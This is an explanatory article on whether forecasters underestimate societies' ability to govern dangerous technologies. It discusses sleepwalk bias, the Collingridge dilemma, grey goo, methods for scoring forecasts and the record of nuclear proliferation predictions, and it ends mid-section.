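# How accurate have forecasts about governing transformative technologies been?

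## What does it mean to underestimate our ability to govern a technology?

Technology governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards, institutions and norms that people use to limit the harm a technology does. Some writers claim that forecasters tend to underestimate how well societies will control dangerous technologies. In 1963, for example, President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty states might have nuclear weapons by 1975; nine have them today. If this tendency is general, gloomy forecasts about controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may also be too pessimistic and deserve somewhat less weight.

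A forecast can differ from the outcome for many reasons, and good governance is only one of them. So the claim that we underestimate our ability to govern a technology has to be broken into parts before anyone can test it.

People often fail to separate different kinds of prediction about a new technology. A capability forecast is about what the technology will be able to do, and when. A hazard forecast is about the harm it will do. A governance forecast is about whether, how soon, how well or at what cost people will bring it under control. For the tiny self-copying machines that began to alarm readers of popular science in the 1980s, "engineers will learn to build them" is a capability forecast, "they will smother the world's plants" is a hazard forecast, and "no government will stop them in time" is a governance forecast. The amount of harm depends on what people do about it, so most people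 who predict the smothering have assumed, without saying so, that no government will act. Governance forecasts are hard to find in the record because many are assumptions of this kind within forecasts of harm.

The word "governance" is fairly recent in this use. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge wrote instead about the "social control" of technology. He meant more than limiting harm. He also wanted people whom decision-makers usually leave out to have a say in the direction of innovation, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A government can succeed at limiting a technology's harm without giving the public more say.

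### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that people underestimated our ability to govern a technology may mean that less harm occurred than forecast, that the response was stronger than forecast, or that control cost less than forecast. People often treat these as a single claim, but one can be true while another is false.

The 2011 reactor failures at Fukushima, Japan, are a good example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, puts the projected number of radiation deaths at roughly zero and credits the aggressive evacuation of nearby towns. But the disruption of the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. A forecaster who expected thousands of radiation deaths would have overestimated the harm from radiation and probably underestimated how vigorous the response would be, while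 one who expected the response itself to cause serious harm would have been right.

A forecast can underestimate how strongly a government will respond and still overestimate what the response will achieve. Suppose a government makes carmakers improve fuel economy much sooner than anyone predicted. Driving a mile now costs less, so people drive more. According to the same article, the extra driving can undo up to a third of the fuel saving, so fuel use could still fall less than predicted.

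Harm can also stay low without any response, if the danger was never real or the machine was never built. The forecast of harm is then wrong, but the error isn't evidence about governance, so low harm alone doesn't prove that the response was strong. Forecasts of harm, response and cost need different evidence: deaths and damage for harm, the dates and contents of laws and treaties for the response, and money spent for cost.

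### Four explanations for a harm that did not occur

When a feared harm doesn't occur, there are four possible explanations. The technology may have arrived but been less dangerous than people thought. It may have arrived late or not at all. Governance may have prevented the harm. Or the danger may have been real and the protection poor, but by luck the harm didn't happen in the years for which we have records. Several of these can be true together, as when a weak rule, a moderate danger and good luck combine. Only the part that governance contributed is evidence that people underestimate governance.

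These explanations can be hard to tell apart even when all the facts are in. Before new particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought that collisions of heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Other experts called this wildly implausible or impossible. Scientists assessed the risk, the collisions went ahead, and the Earth survived. *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents the episode as a possible success of careful risk management, but acknowledges that the assessment may have been closer to a ritual and the outcome a matter of luck. The experts who saw no danger would say that there was nothing to manage, and the outcome is consistent with all of these explanations.

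The nanotechnology that people feared is easier to classify. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* for machines that would build products atom by atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, quotes his warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could out-compete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Writers came to use "grey goo" for the general scenario, in which tiny replicators turn living matter into copies of themselves.

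Nobody is known to have built such a machine, and experts have disagreed about why. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a British workshop thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably a physical impossibility. Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution* reports that a member of the expert panel that published its findings the next year called grey goo "science fiction". Drexler's *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) argues that physical law does not forbid runaway replicators, but that nobody has a reason to do the difficult work of making one, because a fixed factory about the size of a desktop printer that cannot copy itself would make the same products more simply. Researchers had started dropping small self-replicating designs from their plans more than a decade earlier.

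The best explanation here is that the technology did not arrive. If the workshop participants were right about the physics, the hazard was also overstated. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo* recounts that Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that dangerous self-replicating designs should be illegal. But governance played almost no part in the outcome, and luck played none, because no replicator existed that a ban could have stopped or that might have escaped.

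Drexler says he feared the public would fall in love with the technology's benefits, so he sketched a worst case to make readers weigh the risks too. That makes his passage closer to a warning about what could happen if nobody acted than to a forecast of what would happen. It is therefore a mistake to list grey goo among the gloomy forecasts that good governance refuted, since Drexler did not predict it and its absence is not the result of governance.

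### Why forecasters might expect too little of governance

The best-known version of the argument that forecasters are too pessimistic is a short web forum post by the philosopher Stefan Schubert, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Schubert argues that people who predict the future too often assume that everyone else will sleepwalk into disaster, an error he calls sleepwalk bias, when people under pressure tend to act with determination and ingenuity. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to head off a revolution, predictions of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the alarm over the year 2000 computer bug, which programmers fixed.

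Schubert names two causes. One is that extending a trend takes much less thought than working out how people will react to the trend. The other has to do with wording: speakers and listeners slide between warnings and predictions without noticing. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the probability that people act against a danger, *h₁* the probability of disaster if they act, and *h₀* the probability of disaster if they don't. The overall probability of disaster is then

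*a* × *h₁* + (1 − *a*) × *h₀*.

A warning gives only *h₀*. With invented values of 80% for *h₀*, 10% for *h₁* and 90% for *a*, the overall probability comes to 17%. Somebody who hears "80%" as a prediction will decide years later that the speaker was absurdly gloomy, though the warning may have been exactly right. (Scoring a conditional statement whose condition never came true is a problem of its own.)

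Schubert suggests that some people don't label their warnings as warnings because a labelled warning has little force. "Disaster will follow if nobody acts" describes a situation nobody expects, since everyone knows that somebody will do something. "Disaster is likely, all things considered" moves people more, so some forecasters may choose that wording in the hope of prompting action that proves them wrong.

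The sociologist Robert K. Merton had described the mechanism eighty years earlier. His 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of action discussed the self-defeating prediction, which fails because publishing it changes what people do. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on unintended consequences gives the example of warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped spur the farm research that made mass starvation unlikely. Merton later coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the opposite case.

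Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge can find it impossible to get a self-defeating forecast right. Suppose a government acts only when experts put the chance of disaster at 50% or more, and acting cuts that chance from 80% to 10%. If experts announce 80%, the government acts and the true chance becomes 10%, but if they announce 10%, it does nothing and the chance stays at 80%. No number they could publish would match the result. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later post that builds on Schubert's, compares this to shooting at a target that moves whenever you fire, and recommends that forecasters make conditional predictions. An accurate forecast can be possible if the government responds by degrees. For example, if the true chance is 80% minus seven-tenths of the announced figure, an announcement of about 47% is accurate, and higher announcements are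 too pessimistic.

Schubert presents sleepwalk bias as one reason for less pessimism, which other considerations could outweigh. His post is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and he acknowledges that people who study such threats may have already noticed the bias and even overcorrected for it. He also thinks it would be dangerous to relax because of his argument, since acting on an optimistic prediction can make it false, just as acting on a pessimistic one can.

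He added, after readers objected, a list of circumstances in which people really are likely to sleepwalk:

- the disaster comes too fast for anyone to react;
- people can't tell whether it is coming, as before the financial crisis of 2008;
- they can tell, but voters care more about nearer concerns, as with climate change;
- conflict, or the temptation to let others bear the cost, blocks a response;
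- the problem is technically harder than people thought.

He guesses that forecasters don't vary their expectations enough between cases like these and easier ones. If so, they will sometimes expect too much of people, though he thinks they more often expect too little.

The readers' objections were mostly counterexamples. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to stop a war and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Schubert replied that a disaster with ample notice counts against his claim only if observers had wrongly expected people to act. That is fair, but it also weakens his own examples, since an averted disaster supports his claim only if someone had seriously predicted inaction. Another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings with their outcomes, which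 is hard to put together. Schubert's post offers a plausible mechanism and a handful of cases that he picked himself, so sleepwalk bias is a good hypothesis that has not yet been measured.

Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*, went much further than Schubert. In a telephone interview for *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, he stated his "law of slow-moving disasters", which is that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". A single counterexample would refute this law, and readers of the review offered tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade. A defender asked what "fixed in time" could mean, since smoking deaths had fallen in the United States but risen in poorer countries, and the verdict on tobacco depends on whose deaths are counted. A critic answered, more convincingly, that nobody needs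 a full definition to see that a problem isn't fixed if it keeps getting worse decades after doctors established the danger.

Another weakness of Adams's supporting examples is that only nuclear war bears on technology governance. The others on his list, as quoted by readers of Schubert's post, are famine, oil shortage and American debt. Better farming and better drilling are inventions that address famine and oil shortage, but they don't limit the harm from any technology. Merton's famine case has the same weakness because it shows that people react to warnings, but not that they can govern a technology.

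### Why forecasters might expect too much of governance

Psychologists have also found errors that could lead people to overestimate their ability to govern a technology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term planning fallacy for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. An official who promises a safety rule within two years could make the same mistake. The illusion of control, which Ellen Langer described in 1975, is people's belief that they have more influence over an outcome than they do. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* includes it in a list of biases that might distort judgements about existential risk from AI. The list draws on effects that reproduced well, because many experiments on bias had failed to replicate.

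It is uncertain how far these findings apply to forecasts about parliaments and treaties. They also mostly concern how people judge their own plans and powers, whereas sleepwalk bias concerns how people judge what others will do. In the same controversy, regulators could be too confident about their own plans while their critics are too pessimistic about what regulators will do.

Collingridge's dilemma of control, from his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, doesn't rely on claims about psychology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Early on they can change it easily, but they don't know its effects, because those depend on how millions of people will use it. Later they know the effects, but by then other technologies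 depend on this one and would have to change too, which makes control slow and expensive.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harm was obvious, but economies had grown up around the car. A forecaster who considers only how easy a rule would be to impose today will expect too much of governance, because political support for the rule tends to come after the harm, when the rule is much harder to impose.

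Lawyers have a related idea, the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as much the same thing, but they differ in one way that matters for forecasting. Legislating faster would ease the pacing problem, but a legislature in 1908 still would not have known what to forbid.

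*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He considered prediction hopeless and instead recommended corrigibility, which means choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling list his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. They complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

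Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the foresight that he says we lack. Croy resolves this by arguing that knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could predict its consequences much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the car. He thinks the consequences of most technologies are partly predictable.

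The later record supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that experience refutes the dilemma in its starkest form, though the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread. The most striking case is nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the strongest example of his dilemma. The article lists no projected deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and about thirty-five early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl in 1986. By its figures, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Knowledge of reactor accidents was poor, but a few competent organisations ran the plants, hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules, and engineers could add many layers of protection. The article rightly cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare accidents, and that neither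 nuclear waste nor the diversion of material to weapons is under comparable control.

The dilemma warns against expecting too much of governance, but it led its author to underestimate governance in the case he thought clearest. When control was slow and bitterly contested, the usual reason was that scientists had just discovered a new way that harm could occur, often from a product already in wide use, such as the chlorofluorocarbons that deplete the ozone layer. According to the article, such discoveries are likely to predict difficulty better than a technology's novelty does. The article also finds control harder when the harm depends on how people use a general capability, and when a single name covers many different activities, so that rules apply to too much or too little. It puts nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI in that last group.

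## How can a past forecast about governance be scored?

A list of famous failed predictions can't show whether people underestimate governance, because its writer can choose examples to support either answer. In late 1876 William Orton, the president of the Western Union telegraph company, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, he went down in history for the worst decision in American business. A writer could cite Orton and the people who underestimated computers to argue that experts expect too little of technology, or cite the predicted underwater cities and helicopter commutes that never came to argue that they expect too much. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives examples of both kinds.

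*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, optimists list old forecasts that look prescient and sceptics list old forecasts that failed badly. Both lists can be accurate without showing how often forecasters are wrong. If 900 of a thousand forecasts about governance were right, fifty were too gloomy and fifty were too hopeful, a writer could still fill a chapter with twenty of the gloomy ones.

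To test past forecasts fairly, a researcher has to collect them by a rule fixed in advance, decide what counts as a forecast coming true, and score them. The researcher must then compare the scores with those of a simple method that needs no expertise.

### Collecting the forecasts

The rule for selecting forecasts should ignore how they turned out. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, began with serious reports from 1964 to 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations and NASA. Muehlhauser chose the reports for qualities such as visible effort and a demanding audience, and the study's plan was put on public record beforehand. Mullins's team then took as many forecasts with a horizon of at least ten years as they could from each report.

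They found 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to check, but they could establish what had happened for only 435. Leaving out more than four in ten would overstate accuracy if the forecasts that are easy to check are also easy to get right. Governance forecasts would probably be harder to check than most, since statistical offices count people and harvests more carefully than they measure whether a law works.

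A forecaster can also set up the test in advance. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. In his first yearly review, Brooks (2019) left the original post unchanged and added his verdicts in a new column. He was scoring his own predictions, but because he kept the original list, he couldn't drop the failed ones without readers being able to notice.

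Another approach is to collect all the predictions people made about one technology. In 1983, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool did this for the telephone in a retrospective technology assessment. Technology assessment is the study of a new technology's likely effects. Pool gathered predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's effects on society, compared them with what happened, and asked who had foreseen the effects and by what methods.

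Pool found that journalists and reformers had predicted the telephone would defeat crime, while its developers and specialists in law enforcement had not. He also found that historians and social scientists had left very few significant forecasts about the telephone. A search like his recovers context that a list of failed expert predictions would leave out, such as who made each one. It can't give a general rate of error, though, because it covers only one technology, which he already knew had succeeded.

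### Deciding what counts as true

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast must be. A forecast that "governments will bring this technology under control" is also too vague. A forecast that "at least fifty states will have ratified a treaty banning it by 2040" can be scored, but it would come true even if those states ignored the treaty and it limited no harm.

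Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use what they call a clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer a question without asking what it means. In 1988 and 1997 they asked forecasters how likely various countries were to officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. On that definition there are eight nuclear powers today, or nine if we include Israel, which has never declared its weapons. They acknowledge that some of their questions failed the clairvoyance test, and they checked how much the scores changed under other readings.

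When an outcome is hard to define, Muehlhauser describes naming judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. For example, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted whether two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear energy before 2019. Two people named in the question would decide, and three named physicists would settle any disagreement. The same method could be used to score forecasts of whether a regulator will be effective, but it takes a lot of resources, and after thirty years the judges may have died or be unwilling to take part.

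A precise rule can also give silly results. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and counted it as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins recorded a miss of thirteen years. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would be registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted range.

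### Scores and baselines

Pool explained why simply counting hits and misses is an unfair way to score forecasts. In an example that Etheredge (1997) recounts in *What Next?*, Pool imagined three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. He wrote that he would predict the third and also predict that he would be wrong. Even if his probabilities were perfect, his prediction would fail six times in ten.

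The Brier score avoids this problem by using the probability itself. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that a state will build the bomb. The score is 0.2², or 0.04, if the state builds it and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so researchers average over many forecasts.

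Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 expects an average score of 0.16 if she says so and 0.20 if she exaggerates and says 1. Without the squaring, she would expect 0.32 for honesty and 0.20 for exaggeration, so she would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty a proper scoring rule, and Muehlhauser found that some forecasting studies hadn't used one.

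Squaring also hides the direction of the error, which we need to know to test the claim that people underestimate governance. We can find it by comparing the average forecast with how often the event happened. If forecasters give governments a 40% chance of acting, on average, and governments act in 60% of cases, the forecasts are too pessimistic by 20 percentage points.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Open Philanthropy's review reports that in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasting, experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about sixteen percentage points on average, and those of people forecasting outside their own field by about fourteen. Most of the questions were about events three to five years ahead.

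Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. For example, anyone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated. So researchers also measure discrimination, or how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. On the same questions, both groups' forecasts accounted for only about 13% of the variation in outcomes.

Two forecasts also have to cover the same period before anyone can compare them. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Some people mistakenly add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. By the same formula, someone who puts the yearly risk at 2% agrees with someone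 who puts the 25-year risk at about 40%.

A good score may only show that the questions were easy. The software engineer Dan Luu, who marked the predictions of several well-known commentators, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and attributes this largely to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of bad bets. The US National Hurricane Center allows for this problem by distinguishing a forecast's error from its skill. Skill is how much better the forecast does than a baseline, a simple method that anyone could apply.

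Two baselines are useful for scoring governance forecasts. "No change" predicts that the current situation will continue, so a state without the bomb won't get it and a technology without a treaty won't get one. "Base rate" assigns every case a probability equal to the event's frequency in comparable past cases. Here is how they compare in an invented example where two of twenty states build the bomb over 25 years, the same one-in-ten rate as in earlier decades.

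| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every state | 0.25 |
| 30% for every state | 0.13 |
| No change: 0% for every state | 0.10 |
| Base rate: 10% for every state | 0.09 |
| 50% for four states, including the two that build it, and 0% for the rest | 0.05 |

The forecaster who says 30% easily beats a coin toss, but someone who knew nothing about the twenty states could have done better. The last forecaster has skill, even though half of the states she suspected did not do what she predicted.

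When the question is whether governments will act, the no-change baseline predicts that people will sleepwalk. If there was no treaty before, for example, it predicts no treaty now. This baseline should do well over a year or two, because most proposed rules fail in any given year, and worse over decades. Sleepwalk bias amounts to the claim that forecasters stay too close to this baseline.

### Why warnings are hard to score

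Suppose an expert thinks that a disaster is 90% likely if nobody acts and 10% likely if people do. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will act. Her overall forecast is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

In public she mentions only the 90%, and no disaster occurs. She gets 0.81 if we score the 90% as a prediction, which is very poor, but about 0.12 if we score the 34% she actually believed, which is respectable.

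The good outcome is also very weak evidence about whether the 90% was right. By her own figures, there was a 66% chance of a good outcome, and 63 of those 66 percentage points come from the case in which people act. So if no disaster occurs, there is about a 95% chance that people acted and the 90% was never tested.

Comparing the expert with a sceptic shows how weak the evidence is. The sceptic thinks the disaster is only 20% likely if nobody acts, but agrees with the expert about everything else. His overall forecast of disaster is 13%, so he gives a good outcome an 87% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right, and then learned only that no disaster had occurred, should give the sceptic a 57% chance of being right. If she also learned that people had acted, she should return to 50%, because both forecasters gave a good outcome a 90% chance in that case. The outcome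 is strong evidence only if nobody acted. The sceptic gave a good outcome an 80% chance in that case and the expert gave it 10%, so she should be 89% sure that the sceptic was right.

One remedy is to score the forecast of action separately. The expert gave a 70% chance that people would act, so she scores 0.09 if they did and 0.49 if they didn't. This is the most direct test of sleepwalk bias because it doesn't depend on the size of the danger. But few people who issued warnings in the past also wrote down how likely they thought a response was.

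Researchers can also ask conditional questions, such as "How likely is the disaster if there is a treaty by 2035, and how likely if there isn't?" They score the answer whose condition came true and cancel the other. In a single case, the expert's 90% will usually go unscored. Over many cases, people will sometimes fail to act, and researchers can see how often disaster followed. But those cases aren't representative. People may ignore a danger because the evidence for it is weak, and then disaster will follow less often than it would have in the other cases if nobody had acted.

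Conditional questions also show what people disagree about. Two experts could agree that disaster is 90% likely without action and 10% likely with it. But if the first thought inaction 90% likely and the second thought it 10% likely, their overall forecasts of disaster would be 82% and 18%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that such unstated assumptions explain at least some of the wide gap between people's estimates of the risk from AI.

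If a forecast came from a mathematical model, researchers can rerun the model with what people actually did. A climate projection from the 1970s may have missed because its equations were wrong, or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. Putting the real emissions into the old equations separates the two errors. If the equations then give accurate results, researchers can use them with more confidence to estimate what would have happened without any controls, as they have for the ozone layer if there had been no treaty. Most warnings about technology didn't come from a model, so this method works mainly for pollution.

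### What reviews of old forecasts found

Reviews of long-range forecasts mostly report hit rates. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. People were worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. This is a bad sign for governance forecasts, because how a society responds to a technology depends partly on its effects.

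The best-known collection of forecasts is a list of a hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They called all of them very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel rate the list. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

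About 45% of the forecasts passed overall, including about 80% of those in computing and communications but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. The panel gave some of its best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of its worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright recommends looking for sustained trends, in which falling costs let more people experiment and so keep the trend going.

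Whether 45% was a poor result depends on what Kahn and Wiener meant when they said that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were much more overconfident than untrained people, who are right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question. Kahn and Wiener also deny in the book that they are trying to predict the future, but Muehlhauser finds support for reading the list as a prediction in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. The odds they gave for those imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were even more likely.

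That is a fairly convincing finding about calibration, but it doesn't show whether Kahn and Wiener had any skill, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same hundred innovations. The panel's scale also doesn't distinguish between innovations that engineers couldn't build, that nobody wanted to pay for, and that governments stopped. A forecast of nuclear mining that failed because governance succeeded would get the same mark as a forecast of human hibernation that failed because nobody could make it work.

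Mullins's study is larger and did include a baseline. By its rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best, at 48%, and forecasts from expert opinion did badly, at 16%. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%. Events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later. For the baseline, Mullins calculated that a random guess at a date would succeed 21% of the time, and she concluded that every method did better than guessing.

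Her statistics don't support that conclusion for expert opinion. She tested whether a method did significantly *worse* than a guess, and if it didn't, she concluded that it was better. Expert forecasts passed this test even though they succeeded less often than a guess would. Trend forecasts, models and scenarios did score above 21%, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that figure convincing, partly because some of the forecasts didn't predict a date. The comparison between methods is also weak, since all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study. Although his own organisation paid for the results, he advises against drawing major conclusions from them.

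These reviews also contain little about governance. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of a machine, material or technique, which leaves out laws and treaties that might limit the technology. Mullins sorted her forecasts into technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources, with no category for government action. The hit rates are therefore a reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts of any kind, but not evidence of whether forecasts about governance tend to be too pessimistic.

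Muehlhauser's 2019 review concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts. He cites vague wording, missing baselines, and forecasters who often had little reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them. He thought Tetlock's research came closest to what he wanted, but most forecasts in Tetlock's later tournaments looked only one to six months ahead. Very few of the longest forecasts from Tetlock's earlier project had come due when he published his book in 2005. The 25-year forecasts, which concern changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, came due by 2022, and Open Philanthropy added a note to the review in 2023 saying that the results were out.

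## How accurate were forecasts about nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons have a longer record of forecasts than almost any other dangerous technology. In 1946, American intelligence analysts first estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and governments and academics have been predicting which country will get one next ever since. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

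In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons, using declassified American intelligence estimates and English-language work by independent experts. Most forecasters expected far more nuclear states than there turned out to be, and the independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Nobody in the survey disputed that the weapons would keep spreading, and even the optimists argued only that governments could slow the spread. Yusuf neither chose the forecasts by a preset rule nor scored them, so his survey is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

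### How many states would build the bomb?

In February 1963 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in a memorandum that at least eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years, and perhaps many more later as the weapons became cheaper to make. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel is thought to have had one by about 1967. India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, about a year after the ten-year period ended, and South Africa built its bombs later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

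Kennedy raised the worry publicly a month later, at a press conference. Yusuf reports that he predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s, but he was more guarded, according to the transcript. He said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, "unless we are successful", and that a president in the 1970s could possibly face as many as twenty-five. These totals included the four existing nuclear states. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. His figures were therefore a warning about what would happen if such efforts failed, but people who list them among the great failed predictions usually leave out that condition.

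The British writer Leonard Beaton made the longest list of potential nuclear powers. In 1966, after China's test, he named eight states that could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985 and sixteen more that could follow by 1995, for a total of 32. He acknowledged that arms control agreements might change this. Of the 24 states he named, only Pakistan and South Africa built nuclear weapons.

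India's nuclear explosion set off another round of pessimistic forecasts. In 1966 American analysts had thought India was the only state in a position to build the bomb over the next several years. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) named ten more with both the potential and the incentive: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. It thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". This was an explicit governance forecast that governments could postpone the spread of nuclear weapons but couldn't prevent it.

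| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear states within ten years | 2 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 or 20 nuclear states by 1975, if efforts to stop the spread failed | 6, or 7 with India |
| Beaton, 1966 | 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | About 8 with weapons |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 more states with the potential and the incentive | 2 of them built the bomb |

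The number of nuclear powers has since risen only to nine. By Yusuf's count, it would be at least nineteen if every state that forecasters ever considered a top suspect had built nuclear weapons.

Some of these forecasts failed more clearly than others. Yusuf describes Beaton's 32 states in one place as potential nuclear states and in another as members of the nuclear club, which is a much stronger claim. If Beaton meant only that 32 states would be able to build a bomb by 1995, he may have been roughly right. Every state that built the bomb had appeared on a list of suspects beforehand, so the forecasters erred by including too many states. An intelligence analyst whose worst failure would be to miss a new nuclear power has a good reason to keep the list long.

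### Bombs that came as a surprise

Forecasters also erred in the other direction. In 1948 American intelligence put the most likely date of a first Soviet test at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. Analysts repeated the 1953 estimate in a report circulated in August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

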